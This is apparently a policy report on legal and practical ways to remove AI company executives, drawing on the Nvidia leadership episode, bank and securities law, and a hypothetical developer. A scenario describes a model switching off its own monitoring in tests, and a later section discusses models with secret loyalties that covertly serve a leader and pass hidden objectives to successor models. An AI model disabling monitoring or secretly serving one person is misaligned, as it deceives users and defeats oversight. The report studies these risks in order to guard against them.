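The security assurance would be easier to judge if the public knew who gave it. Nvidia's announcement did not identify the officials, and CBS News reported that Rubio was left out of the push to reinstate Huang, according to Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump’s secret maneuver* (2026). If so, the official who oversaw the warning took no part in the campaign to set it aside. A removal rule could require any official who vouches for a suspended executive to do so in a signed statement that lists the agencies they consulted.

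### Why the board changed its mind twice

The directors declared their confidence in Huang and withdrew it within four days. They then ruled out reinstating him, but reinstated him six days later. They never published a reason for withdrawing their confidence. Three explanations are plausible, and the evidence for each changed in a different way.

| Possible reason | Known by November 8 | New by November 12 | Position on November 23 |
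|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Reports of the intelligence findings, and Huang's admission of an affair | More reports of chip smuggling, and a congressional deadline | Officials had offered assurances, but the board's inquiry was open |
| Workplace conduct | No published report of a relationship with an employee | Report of a relationship with an executive who reported to him | The board's announcement did not mention it |
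| Market losses | Shares had not yet traded after the admission | A loss heading for about $470 billion over two days | Shares rose 31.5 percent on his return |

The security evidence available to the board probably changed least. The board had already seen the first reports when it declared its confidence, and its lawyers had been working for only two days when he left. New allegations increased the pressure. The Information, citing two people familiar with Alice Huang, reported that her network of businesses had helped move at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China. But the directors could not have tested that claim by November 12.

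Workplace conduct fits the timing better. A chief executive has power over the pay and career of anyone who reports to him, and a board can judge such a relationship without classified evidence. The Harbor Ledger published its report late on November 11, when the directors were already considering Hale's future, though they may have known about it earlier. Hale later acknowledged an affair with a senior Corvane executive in his Senate testimony.

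The directors may have acted faster because the share price had fallen, but that doesn't explain why they thought removing Huang would help. Shares fell more than 10 percent further in early trading on November 12. Investors disliked the scandal but seem to have feared losing Huang more, so the share price explains his return better than his departure.

The second relationship most likely made the board unwilling to wait any longer, after the security reports had already weakened Huang's position. If so, the reinstatement is harder to defend, because the officials' assurances addressed only the security concerns. The directors did not explain why his workplace conduct no longer disqualified him. They also said they were satisfied with his candour before their own lawyers had finished investigating. "The board has reached its verdict before the evidence is in," Kakabadse said. Mark Levine,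 New York City's comptroller, who helps manage pension funds that own about 5 million Nvidia shares, said the directors had shown they were not independent.

Putting Huang on paid leave from November 8 would have avoided both reversals. Trump might still have pressed for his return, but the board could have answered that it was waiting for Kim's report.

### What the missing successor cost

According to Bloomberg, Nvidia had no clear succession plan for Huang, the only chief executive it had ever had. In January he had said, "There will never be one like me" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). As many as 60 managers reported directly to him.

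Kress therefore had to run Nvidia while staying on as finance chief. The day after she took over, a representative of the board said the board was still choosing a search firm, although a Bloomberg source had said earlier that an outside firm was already helping to identify candidates. Several of Huang's relatives still worked at Nvidia, and some senior executives reportedly worried about divided loyalties, according to The Indian Express' *Jensen Huang’s return not Nvidia plan, but daughter’s influence concerning* (2026).

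It is hard to tell how much of the shareholders' losses came from Nvidia having no successor ready. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) cites a report that the shares' rise on November 23 erased the losses from his absence. The rise was 31.5 percent, so the shares had fallen by up to about 24 percent while he was away. Some of that fall would probably have happened even with a successor ready, because investors also feared what the investigations might find. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, downgraded the shares even though he did not expect Nvidia to have major trouble operating during the search.

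The lack of a plan probably hurt the board more by weakening its ability to resist pressure. With only an interim chief executive in place, the board could bring Huang back without dismissing anyone, and his supporters could compare him with an unknown. A permanent successor would have made his return more awkward and expensive. Nvidia's directors had outside lawyers before Huang left, so they were better prepared than OpenAI's directors seem to have been in 2023, but they too lacked a permanent successor and a public explanation. Even a good plan might not have withstood pressure from the White House, because Nvidia would still have needed its export licences.

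### Investigations and reforms since his return

By December 3, the board's inquiry had produced no public findings. Trump had said in November that the FBI was "looking into it in terms of something else", without explaining further. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible chip smuggling, though a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not view the company as a target. The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, among other matters, and California's attorney general has demanded details of chips and confidential information that may have gone to China.

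Jensen Huang answered questions from House lawmakers behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Lawmakers said Teter contradicted him in testimony the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had told them that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations, which he had not mentioned. Nvidia declined to comment. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

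Senators from both parties attacked Huang's judgement. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the company preserve its records. The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to appear on December 9, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify on December 17. Warren wants tighter limits on chip exports. None of these demands would give a public body the power to vet or remove a technology executive.

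Nvidia's own reforms are more relevant to that problem. A new committee of independent directors now oversees export controls and national security, and Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to both the board and the chief executive. The obvious weakness is that the chief security officer and a new vice-president for global intelligence will report to Huang. If a foreign intelligence service targets him again, the employees best placed to notice will have to decide whether to bypass him and tell the board, knowing that he can dismiss them.

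## Removal and bars by regulators and courts

A federal regulator can charge the head of an American bank with misconduct, suspend them the same day and, if it proves its case, dismiss them and bar them from banking for life. The US securities regulator, British authorities and state attorneys general have related powers. No public body is known to have had the power to dismiss the head of Nvidia in November 2026. The existing rules weren't written for AI, but a removal statute for AI developers would probably borrow from them.

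### What a bank regulator has to prove

The main power is in section 1818(e) of title 12 of the US Code, which govinfo, the US government's publishing site, reproduces. To remove or bar someone, the regulator must show three things:

1. Misconduct: he broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached his fiduciary duty (his duty of loyalty and care to the bank).
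2. Effect: because of the misconduct, the bank has suffered a loss or other damage or probably will, or depositors' interests have suffered or could suffer, or he gained from it.
3. Culpability: the misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

The regulator must show at least one item from each of the three lists. A loan officer who breaks a lending rule by mistake and loses the bank millions meets the first two requirements, but the regulator cannot remove or bar him because he was neither dishonest nor reckless.

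The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, explains the test to its enforcement staff in a manual, *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022). The agency must prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Culpability usually means deception, concealment, fraud or theft. If the person was not dishonest, the agency can still establish culpability by showing that he knowingly took abnormal risks or kept taking obvious ones. A job title alone proves little, so staff look at what he did and whether he ignored warnings from auditors or regulators.

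The power covers controlling shareholders and some outside contractors as well as directors, officers and employees. A similar rule could apply at Larkfield, the invented developer, to the retired founder with 55 percent of the votes. The FDIC can also bring a case against a banker up to six years after he leaves, even if he resigned.

In a contested case, the regulator serves a notice that sets out the facts, and the hearing normally begins 30 to 60 days later. Once the parties are told that the case is ready for a final decision, the agency has 90 days to make it. The order usually takes effect 30 days after the banker receives it. The banker can appeal to a federal court of appeals within those 30 days, but the appeal does not pause the order unless the court says so. There is no deadline for getting from the start of the hearing to the final submission, so a complicated case can take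 much longer.

The order has no end date and bars him from every insured bank and credit union, and from the agencies that regulate banks. It also forbids him to vote for a bank's directors, which matters most for an owner. To work at a particular bank again, he needs a waiver from both the agency that barred him and that bank's regulator, and they must publish it. The FDIC will consider how long the order has been in force, whether he repaid any losses and what he has done since, but it will not accept an argument that the original order was wrong.

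### Suspension before a hearing

Once a regulator has served its charges, it can suspend the banker immediately if it decides this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension lasts until the regulator drops the charges or a final order takes effect. The banker has ten days to ask a federal court to lift it.

The regulator can suspend a banker without proving misconduct, effect or culpability if prosecutors have charged him with a crime of dishonesty that carries more than a year in prison. It can do so only if his staying may threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. The 1966 law that created this power gave the banker no hearing before or after the suspension. A federal court ruled in 1976 that an Illinois bank president was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards, and Congress added one in 1978.

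In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a suspended bank president had been offered a hearing soon enough. Mallen ran a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In December 1986, a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the FDIC and to his own bank. The FDIC suspended him the next month without hearing him first, then scheduled a hearing for 19 days after he asked for one. The statute allowed the agency up to 90 days from his request to issue its decision.

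The court ruled unanimously for the FDIC. It accepted that Mallen's job was a form of property, which the government could not take from him without due process. To judge whether the delay was fair, the justices weighed how much it hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. The last factor counted heavily against Mallen, because the suspension was unlikely to be baseless when an independent grand jury had already found probable cause to believe that he had committed a felony. The indictment had already hurt his reputation, and an acquittal would have ended the suspension.

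The justices had been stricter with the state in 1979, in the case of a racehorse trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. He was likely to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove its case. An AI executive faces the same danger, because even a few weeks' absence could make him miss a release he had worked on for a year.

Mallen's case also shows why regulators value the criminal route. The FDIC had held long hearings in September and October 1986 on removing him for misconduct, but the judge withdrew before reaching a decision, so the hearings produced no result.

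If suspensions leave a national bank with too few directors to hold a valid vote, bank law gives the remaining directors all the board's powers. If the regulator suspends every director, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, appoints temporary replacements.

### Unfitness under US securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a federal court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of any company with publicly registered shares. To impose the bar, the court must find that the person violated the main rules against securities fraud and that their conduct "demonstrates unfitness" for such a post. The law required "substantial unfitness" until 2002, when Congress dropped the word "substantial" because, according to a Senate report, courts were refusing to impose bars even for egregious misconduct.

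Judges usually weigh six factors:

- how serious the violation was
- whether the person had offended before
- what position he held at the time
- how far he acted knowingly
- how much money he had at stake
- how likely he is to do it again

The factors come from a law professor's article. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, approved them in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ratilal K. Patel* (1995), a case somewhat like that of an AI executive hiding a safety test. Patel was a founder of the drug company Par Pharmaceutical. Par told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had tested its version of a blood-pressure drug, but it had run the required studies on a different formulation. Patel knew this, and he also gave an FDA inspector a switched sample. He sold about $1.6 million of his shares more than a year before Par recalled the drug. The share price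 fell 28.75 percent in two trading days after the recall, so the trial judge calculated that he had avoided a loss of $453,203.

The judge barred Patel for life, but the appeals court reversed the bar and sent the question back to the judge. Patel had no earlier offences, and the judge had given little reason to expect another one except that he was a founder who had misused his position. The appeals court wanted a factual basis for predicting another offence. It also told the judge to consider a bar for a few years or in one industry before imposing one for life.

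Brent Bankosky's misconduct was less serious than Patel's. He worked for the drug company Takeda and made $63,000 by buying options in firms with which it was secretly negotiating. He told the SEC under oath that he had known nothing about one deal before it was announced, but his emails showed he had worked on it. The SEC asked for a lifetime bar, but the trial judge imposed a ten-year one. The Second Circuit upheld the ten-year bar in *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013), applying the lower standard of 2002. An appeals court will overturn a bar only if it is convinced the trial judge made a clear error of judgement.

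This power has two large gaps for AI. It depends on securities fraud, so it does not reach a chief executive who endangers the public without deceiving investors or trading on inside information. It also bars people only from posts at companies with registered shares, so a barred executive could then run a private AI developer.

### How Elon Musk kept his job at Tesla

On August 7, 2018, Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. Tesla's shares rose more than 6 percent that day. The SEC (2018) alleged that he had not discussed the price or other specific terms with any potential funder. In late September, it sued him for fraud and asked the court to remove him as chief executive (AP, *Tesla and Elon Musk to pay $40 million to settle SEC case*, 2018).

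They settled two days later. Musk had to step down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years but stayed chief executive. He and Tesla each paid a $20 million penalty. Tesla also had to appoint an independent chair and two new independent directors, and set up a committee to oversee Musk's communications with investors. Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court decided whether he was fit to run the company.

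The settlement gave the SEC a quick and certain result, whereas a trial might have taken years, and the new committee addressed the misconduct the SEC had alleged. The settlement is a weaker model for AI. An independent chair can convene the directors without the chief executive and set their agenda, which might have helped the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. But the chief executive would still direct the training runs and approve the releases. A regulator settling a case about a hidden safety test would need to remove those powers, even if the chief executive kept the title.

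### Prohibition and disqualification in Britain

British financial regulators have a simpler test than American ones. Under section 56 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can prohibit someone from working in regulated finance if it considers that person not "fit and proper". The Prudential Regulation Authority has a similar power. Neither regulator has to show that the person gained or that anyone lost money. The order can cover one type of job or all regulated work, and it lasts until the regulator revokes it.

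The procedure gives the person much more protection. After the regulator's decision notice, they have 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The prohibition can't take effect until the tribunal case and any further appeal have finished. In the meantime, the regulator can put urgent conditions on a senior manager's approval.

The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, shows how long it can take to bar an executive. In October 2019 the bank sent the FCA a letter, which Staley had approved, containing misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley left Barclays in November 2021. The FCA announced its decision to ban him from senior posts in October 2023, and the tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025, more than five years after the letter. The case is still a useful precedent for removing an executive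 who misleads his overseers.

The Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 covers directors of every kind of British company, including AI companies, whether listed or private. A court that finds a director of an insolvent company unfit must disqualify him for 2 to 15 years. If the company is solvent, the government can apply for disqualification when it thinks this is in the public interest, and the court can impose up to 15 years. While disqualified, a director may not manage any company, directly or indirectly, without a court's permission. Many directors avoid a trial by signing an undertaking with the same effect. The act gives the government no power to suspend a director while the case is running.

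| | US bank removal | SEC bar | UK prohibition order | UK disqualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Regulator proves misconduct, effect and culpability | Court finds securities fraud and unfitness | Regulator shows he is not fit and proper | Court finds him unfit to manage a company |
| Speed | Suspension possible as soon as he receives the charges | No routine suspension during the lawsuit | No ban until appeals end, though urgent conditions are possible | No suspension before the court's order |
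| Duration | No end date | A fixed term or life | No end date | 2 to 15 years after insolvency, otherwise up to 15 |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court, with the order normally still in force | Federal appeals court, which defers to the trial judge | Upper Tribunal, then the Court of Appeal on points of law | A higher court |

American bank law allows the fastest action but has the most demanding test for a final order. British financial law has a broad test but delays the ban. A government that combined the broad test with immediate removal could remove an AI executive for annoying a minister, and he might lose control of his company before a court heard him. A safer combination for AI would let the regulator suspend someone quickly on specific evidence, with a judge's review within days, but require the regulator to prove its full case before imposing a ban.

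### Attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities, and in some states they can sue to have a director removed. California law lets a court remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and bar that person from re-election for a period. New York's attorney general used similar powers against the National Rifle Association, a non-profit that campaigns for gun rights. She sued in August 2020 and accused its leader, Wayne LaPierre, of spending its money on himself. LaPierre announced his resignation days before the trial in January 2024. A jury found him liable the next month, and in July a judge barred him from paid posts at the association for ten years.

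Of the five best-known American developers, only OpenAI is controlled by a charity. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states' attorneys general oversee it, and OpenAI's lawyers might dispute whether California's rule on removing directors applies. A successful suit could remove Altman from the Foundation's board but would not in itself end his job as the company's chief executive. That would still be up to the Foundation's other directors, who might be more willing to act after a court had found him dishonest.

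In 2024 Elon Musk brought a private lawsuit that asked the court, among other things, to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and had given it about $38 million. He claimed that the two men had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business.

The three-week trial in Oakland ended on May 18, 2026, when a jury found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the case. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), each claim had its own cut-off date, between August 2021 and August 2022, and jurors found that any harm had occurred before those dates.

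The court therefore did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had done wrong or should be removed. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) predicted that he would challenge both the finding on timing and the dismissal. A separate appeal to the same court concerns his company xAI's claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres, and has no bearing on who runs OpenAI.

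If Musk won his appeal on timing, he would still have to prove his claims and persuade a judge that removal was the right remedy. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a non-profit, and that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk did own a rival developer, and that conflict of interest is a good reason not to rely on private lawsuits to remove people from control. A public authority would have less to gain from disrupting OpenAI, and it could act on evidence of danger without waiting for a founder or donor to sue.

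### What the Constitution allows

Any American statute for removing AI executives would have to satisfy the due process rule that the U.S. Supreme Court applied to Mallen. This is difficult because a chief executive who hides a safety test may have committed no crime, in which case no grand jury will have reviewed the evidence before the regulator suspends him. The Court was flexible again in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), when it let a state university suspend a campus police officer without pay before hearing him, but police had already charged him with a felony.

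The bank statute allows suspension on the regulator's own charges, and *Mallen* did not decide whether that is constitutional in every case. An AI statute would be less open to constitutional challenge if it included a substitute for the grand jury. A judge could review the evidence before the suspension or within a few days after it, or an independent technical panel could confirm that the test failure was real. The executive would also need a prompt hearing with a fixed deadline for the decision. Congress could adapt the timetable that the FRONTIER Act sets for orders against models.

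The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. In 1943 Congress cut off the salaries of three named federal officials whom a House committee had accused of subversive views. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Lovett* (1946), treating permanent exclusion from government work as a punishment.

*United States v. Brown* (1965) extended this protection to members of a group. Congress had made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to serve as an officer of a trade union. The court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could keep dangerous people out of union office only through a general rule about acts or characteristics, and had to let courts decide who fitted it. The majority found party membership too crude a substitute for such a rule. It distinguished an older law that kept people at securities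 firms from serving as bank directors, because that law addressed a conflict of interest that anyone in that position would have.

A law that barred Larkfield's founder by name would therefore probably fail. A law that barred members of a political movement from running AI developers because some of them wanted to seize power might fail too. Congress could more safely bar anyone whom a court or regulator finds to have deceived a safety auditor. It could probably also bar majority shareholders from serving as chief executive, since that rule would resemble the one for bank directors.

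Past misconduct can also be grounds for a bar. In *De Veau v. Braisted* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that kept convicted felons out of office in waterfront unions, which gangsters had infiltrated. The law excluded felons to clean up the docks, not to punish them further for old crimes.

A law that names someone is not always an unconstitutional bill of attainder. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, because the law had a legitimate purpose and did not punish him. In 2024 a federal appeals court likewise rejected TikTok's claim that a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it was a bill of attainder. Congress may therefore have more freedom to order the sale of a named developer than to end a named person's career. But a court would look closely at a forced sale whose real purpose was to punish the founder.

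### A hidden safety test at Larkfield

Suppose Congress copied the bank test for AI, replacing only "bank" with "developer". Before a release, Larkfield's evaluators find that the new model switched off its own monitoring in 9 of 50 trials, when the company's safety framework allows none. The chief executive reads the report, emails a subordinate to leave the result out of the board's papers, and assures the directors that the model passed. Three months after the release, when the model has not yet harmed anyone, the security chief finds the email and takes it to the regulator.

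Misconduct is fairly easy to prove in this case because the chief executive breached his fiduciary duty by lying to the directors about a release they had to oversee. The regulator could also call the release an unsafe practice, but experts might disagree about how dangerous the model was, and the regulator does not need to settle that question to prove the breach of duty.

Culpability could also be shown, because the FDIC lists concealment as an example of dishonesty. He might say he thought the test was badly designed. That could explain why he released the model, but he would still have to explain why he told the board that the model had passed. The email and the board's papers would be strong evidence that he knew the result and hid it.

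Effect is the hardest element to prove. Larkfield has lost nothing, so the regulator would have to show that it "will probably suffer" a loss or other damage. If the release creates a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $200 million, but a loss is very unlikely. A 60 percent chance of a $1 million loss would meet the test, although the expected loss is only $600,000. This test suits a bank with a portfolio of bad loans, but it would exclude the rare catastrophes that are the main reason for removing an AI executive.

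The regulator could instead try to show that he gained. A bonus for releasing the model on time, or a sale of shares like Patel's, might be enough. The regulator could also argue that keeping his job was a benefit. But an executive who hid the test out of ambition or overconfidence might have gained nothing that anyone could trace to the lie.

The remaining option is harm to depositors, but an AI company has no depositors. A parallel statute for government-backed mortgage companies, also on govinfo, omits depositors from the test, which leaves only damage to the company or gain to the person. If Congress followed that version, a danger to the public would count only so far as it damaged Larkfield. Congress would do better to keep the bank statute's clause and replace depositors with the public. That clause requires only that depositors' interests "could be prejudiced", a much lower standard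 than a probable loss. Under that wording, 9 failures in 50 trials might well be enough, though the regulator would need experts to explain how a model without monitoring could hurt people.

Congress could also drop the element of effect for a few specific acts. Bank law already does this for deliberate violations of certain rules on reporting money transactions, where the regulator need not show any loss or gain. An AI statute could do the same when an executive knowingly hides or falsifies the result of a safety test that the developer's own framework requires. The wording would have to exclude clerical errors and honest disputes about what a result meant, or a hostile official could use a late form as grounds for removal. Under such a statute, the regulator could act against Larkfield's chief executive before the model hurt anyone, and the case would depend on what he knew and what he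 told the board.

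## Making a removal take effect

After an order removing Larkfield's chief executive, the board or regulator would still have to change passwords, transfer his shares and take away any other means he has of directing the company. They would have to do this fast enough that he couldn't use one of these means to protect the others.

Arm China, a joint venture that licenses the British company Arm's chip designs, needed almost two years to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. *Arm Loses China* (Cyrus, 2021) reports that the directors voted 7 to 1 to dismiss him in June 2020. But Wu held the company's seal, or chop, which gives documents legal force in China. He refused to hand it over, and Arm accused him of spreading "fear and confusion" among employees, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. Wu went on running the business almost as an independent company and refused to leave when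 the owners dismissed him again in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. He lost control only after Arm sought a new seal and new registration documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*.

American companies don't depend on a chop, but an AI developer may depend on signing keys. A signing key is a secret code used to mark a model or program as approved, and a company can set its machines to run only files that carry the mark. A dismissed executive who kept a key could mark his own altered model as approved.

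### Cutting off access

The security team should cut off the chief executive's access as the directors tell him, or a few minutes before. Any later, and he could copy the weights or delete messages. Much earlier, and a failed login would warn him. The team has to deal with several things at once:

- his accounts, including sessions already open on his phone and laptop, which can survive a change of password
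- signing keys, which the team must replace because he may have copied them
- weights and training systems, including access through assistants who act on his orders
- AI agents running with his permissions, which could carry on working after he has gone

At Larkfield this job would fall to the security chief, who reports to the man she must lock out. She would need a written board resolution and a second person to confirm that she had carried it out. The cloud company also needs to know beforehand whose instructions to accept, or he could phone it and ask for his access back. If he alone holds a vital key, locking him out could also lock the company out of its own systems, so the directors should have someone test the recovery keys first.

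Suspending an executive's access is easier to reverse than dismissing him, because he can get his passwords back within the hour if the suspension was wrong. But a suspension doesn't recover any weights he has already copied, so the security team should check the previous few months of export logs on the same day.

### A successor, the records and a freeze

Nvidia had no permanent successor ready when Jensen Huang resigned as CEO. The board accepted his resignation on November 11, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Nvidia named Colette Kress interim CEO when it announced the resignation the next day, so employees knew at once who was in charge. At an AI developer, the successor also needs the practical powers of the post, such as the power to approve training runs and give orders to the cloud company.

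Next the company has to preserve its records. It should switch off automatic deletion, copy the executive's devices, and keep the training data, the code and the history of changes to both. These files may be the only way to find out later whether he tampered with a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends storing such records where nobody can alter them, since senior staff may otherwise edit the evidence against them.

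The successor should then freeze the models and the standing instructions that govern their behaviour. One person can change those instructions in minutes. In May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change for its chatbot Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. During the freeze, any change should need approval from two people who have no obligations to the removed leader, with a faster process for urgent security fixes.

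To check that the freeze holds, the company can take a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its weights that changes if the weights change. Banerjee and Aarne propose comparing the models in use with stored fingerprints at regular intervals. This doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly, so the company would have to pause its training runs or log them in much more detail. Even a two-week pause could leave a great deal of a leading developer's computing power idle, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that lost productivity discourages companies from adopting many of these measures.

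### Shares, board seats and loyal managers

Suspending Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would have achieved little if he had kept his influence over the company's shares. Zhang had founded Wingtech, the Chinese company that owns the Dutch chipmaker. He had allegedly placed large orders with another of his companies, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). In October 2025, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended him and put the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration. It also appointed a director, whom Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) lists among the company's leaders. The court confirmed the suspension in February 2026, which left a European team in charge, CNA's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* reported.

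The order worked in Europe but not in China. Nexperia's head office complained that its Chinese unit ignored instructions, and the unit said head office had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which it makes chips. The Chinese government had blocked exports from the unit's plant for several weeks, and Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. By August 2026, the Chinese unit claimed to be mass-producing chips from larger wafers without Dutch supplies, according to the state-run China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026).

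Wingtech also sued, and a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment arm, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries and that Wingtech promised to use "all legal means" to regain control.

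An American developer with American owners and data centres would be less exposed to a foreign government. But it might have an overseas office whose managers are loyal to the removed leader. If those managers had a copy of the weights and enough computing power, they could break away more easily than a chip factory could.

The court in the Nexperia case did by order what a voting trust does by agreement. In a voting trust, the owner transfers his shares to independent trustees, who vote them while he keeps the dividends and the proceeds of any sale. US defence agencies sometimes accept this arrangement when a foreign company owns a contractor. A voting trust at Larkfield would stop the retired founder from using his 55 percent of the votes to reinstate the chief executive. The trustees would need to be paid and would have great power over a company in which they had no money at stake. The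 founder would also have to consent to the trust unless a court or statute could compel him.

A forced sale ends the founder's ownership, but selling a large stake quickly may fetch a poor price, and even that could give him billions to spend on a rival. Converting his special shares into ordinary ones would cost less. Larkfield's founder would keep his 8 percent of the company but have only 8 percent of the votes. He would probably demand compensation for the lost control, and other investors might worry that the government could do the same to them.

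An executive who leaves office may still have the right to appoint directors. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 but kept the right to fill some board seats, and that September he appointed two directors without warning the company. A removal order should therefore cancel any right the removed person has to appoint directors, any agreement that obliges other shareholders to vote with that person, and any advisory role that gives access to meetings or confidential plans.

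Dismissing everyone the removed leader hired would cripple the company and punish people for having worked for him. His successor could instead identify the few people able to restore his access or alter a model for him, and move them to other work while investigators question them.

### How removed leaders keep or regain control

Martin Shkreli resigned as head of the drug company Turing after his arrest for securities fraud in 2015, but remained a large shareholder. A federal judge later found that he had continued to direct the company, even from prison, and in 2022 she barred him from the drug industry for life. To prevent this kind of shadow control, a removal order can forbid the removed person to give instructions and require staff to report any they receive. An independent monitor with access to the company's messages can check for violations. Monitors are expensive, slow decisions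 down and may miss conversations on private phones, so they work best alongside a voting trust.

An executive who loses a position at one company can also start another company with the same people. John Meriwether left the investment bank Salomon Brothers in 1991 after a trader he supervised made false bids for government bonds. The SEC suspended him for only three months. He then founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management with several former Salomon colleagues, and in 1998 fourteen banks and brokers had to rescue it with $3.6 billion. An AI executive could regroup much faster. Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff.

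An industry-wide bar would stop the leader from running the new company, but his staff could still join it. The bar needs a public register so that investors and employers can find out who is barred. Britain already has a searchable register of disqualified directors. A register for AI would work better if cloud companies had to check it before renting out enough computing power to train a frontier model. It would cost little to run, but a mistaken entry could ruin someone's career. A barred person could also move to a country that ignored the register.

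A relative can hold the post for the removed person. When Alabama's constitution prevented Governor George Wallace from serving a second consecutive term, his wife Lurleen ran in 1966 and won, and he became her adviser on a salary of $1 a year. Voters knew about the arrangement, whereas a company might conceal one. A removed person can also keep influence through a fund he controls. Allen Wu ran an investment fund called Alphatecture while he headed Arm China, and the fund reportedly offered the company's customers discounts on chip designs if they invested in it, according to ZDNet's *Arm’s fired China JV CEO refuses to leave*. A rule can count shares held by the removed person's close relatives, and by funds he controls, as his own. It can also presume that a relative who succeeds him is acting for him. Some relatives are independent and well qualified, so they should be able to rebut the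 presumption.

The simplest way to get around a removal is for the removed leader to return a few days later. Altman returned within five days and Huang within eleven, although Nvidia's board had publicly ruled out Huang's return, as dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Bars Huang's CEO Return* (2026) reported. A law could forbid a return until the investigation ends and require a published waiver for any return after that. The company might lose an innocent leader for months, so the investigators would need a deadline.

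### Models that favour the removed leader

A leader who loses his post, passwords and votes may still leave behind a model that secretly works for him while seeming to serve its users. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty. The model might pass him information, give his successor bad advice, or help train the next model to have the same loyalty.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) distinguishes narrow secret loyalties from broad ones. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action when it meets a particular signal, while a model with a broad one looks in every conversation for opportunities to help whoever it is loyal to, and decides for itself how to do so. Researchers have built only narrow ones. In 2025 Forethought judged that nobody could easily give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing, a protection that would weaken as AI replaced those colleagues.

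A model can also defer to a leader without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation may well be right, but a successor would still want to correct a model that consulted the previous leader's opinions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) includes AI company executives among the people to whom a model might be secretly loyal.

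Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether the main US computer crime law covers employees who subvert a model using access they were allowed to have. A removal rule should therefore explicitly forbid such subversion.

### How reliable are the audits?

Forethought proposes that outside auditors investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. It wants them to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. In a 2025 experiment it cites, every team with the training data found a hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

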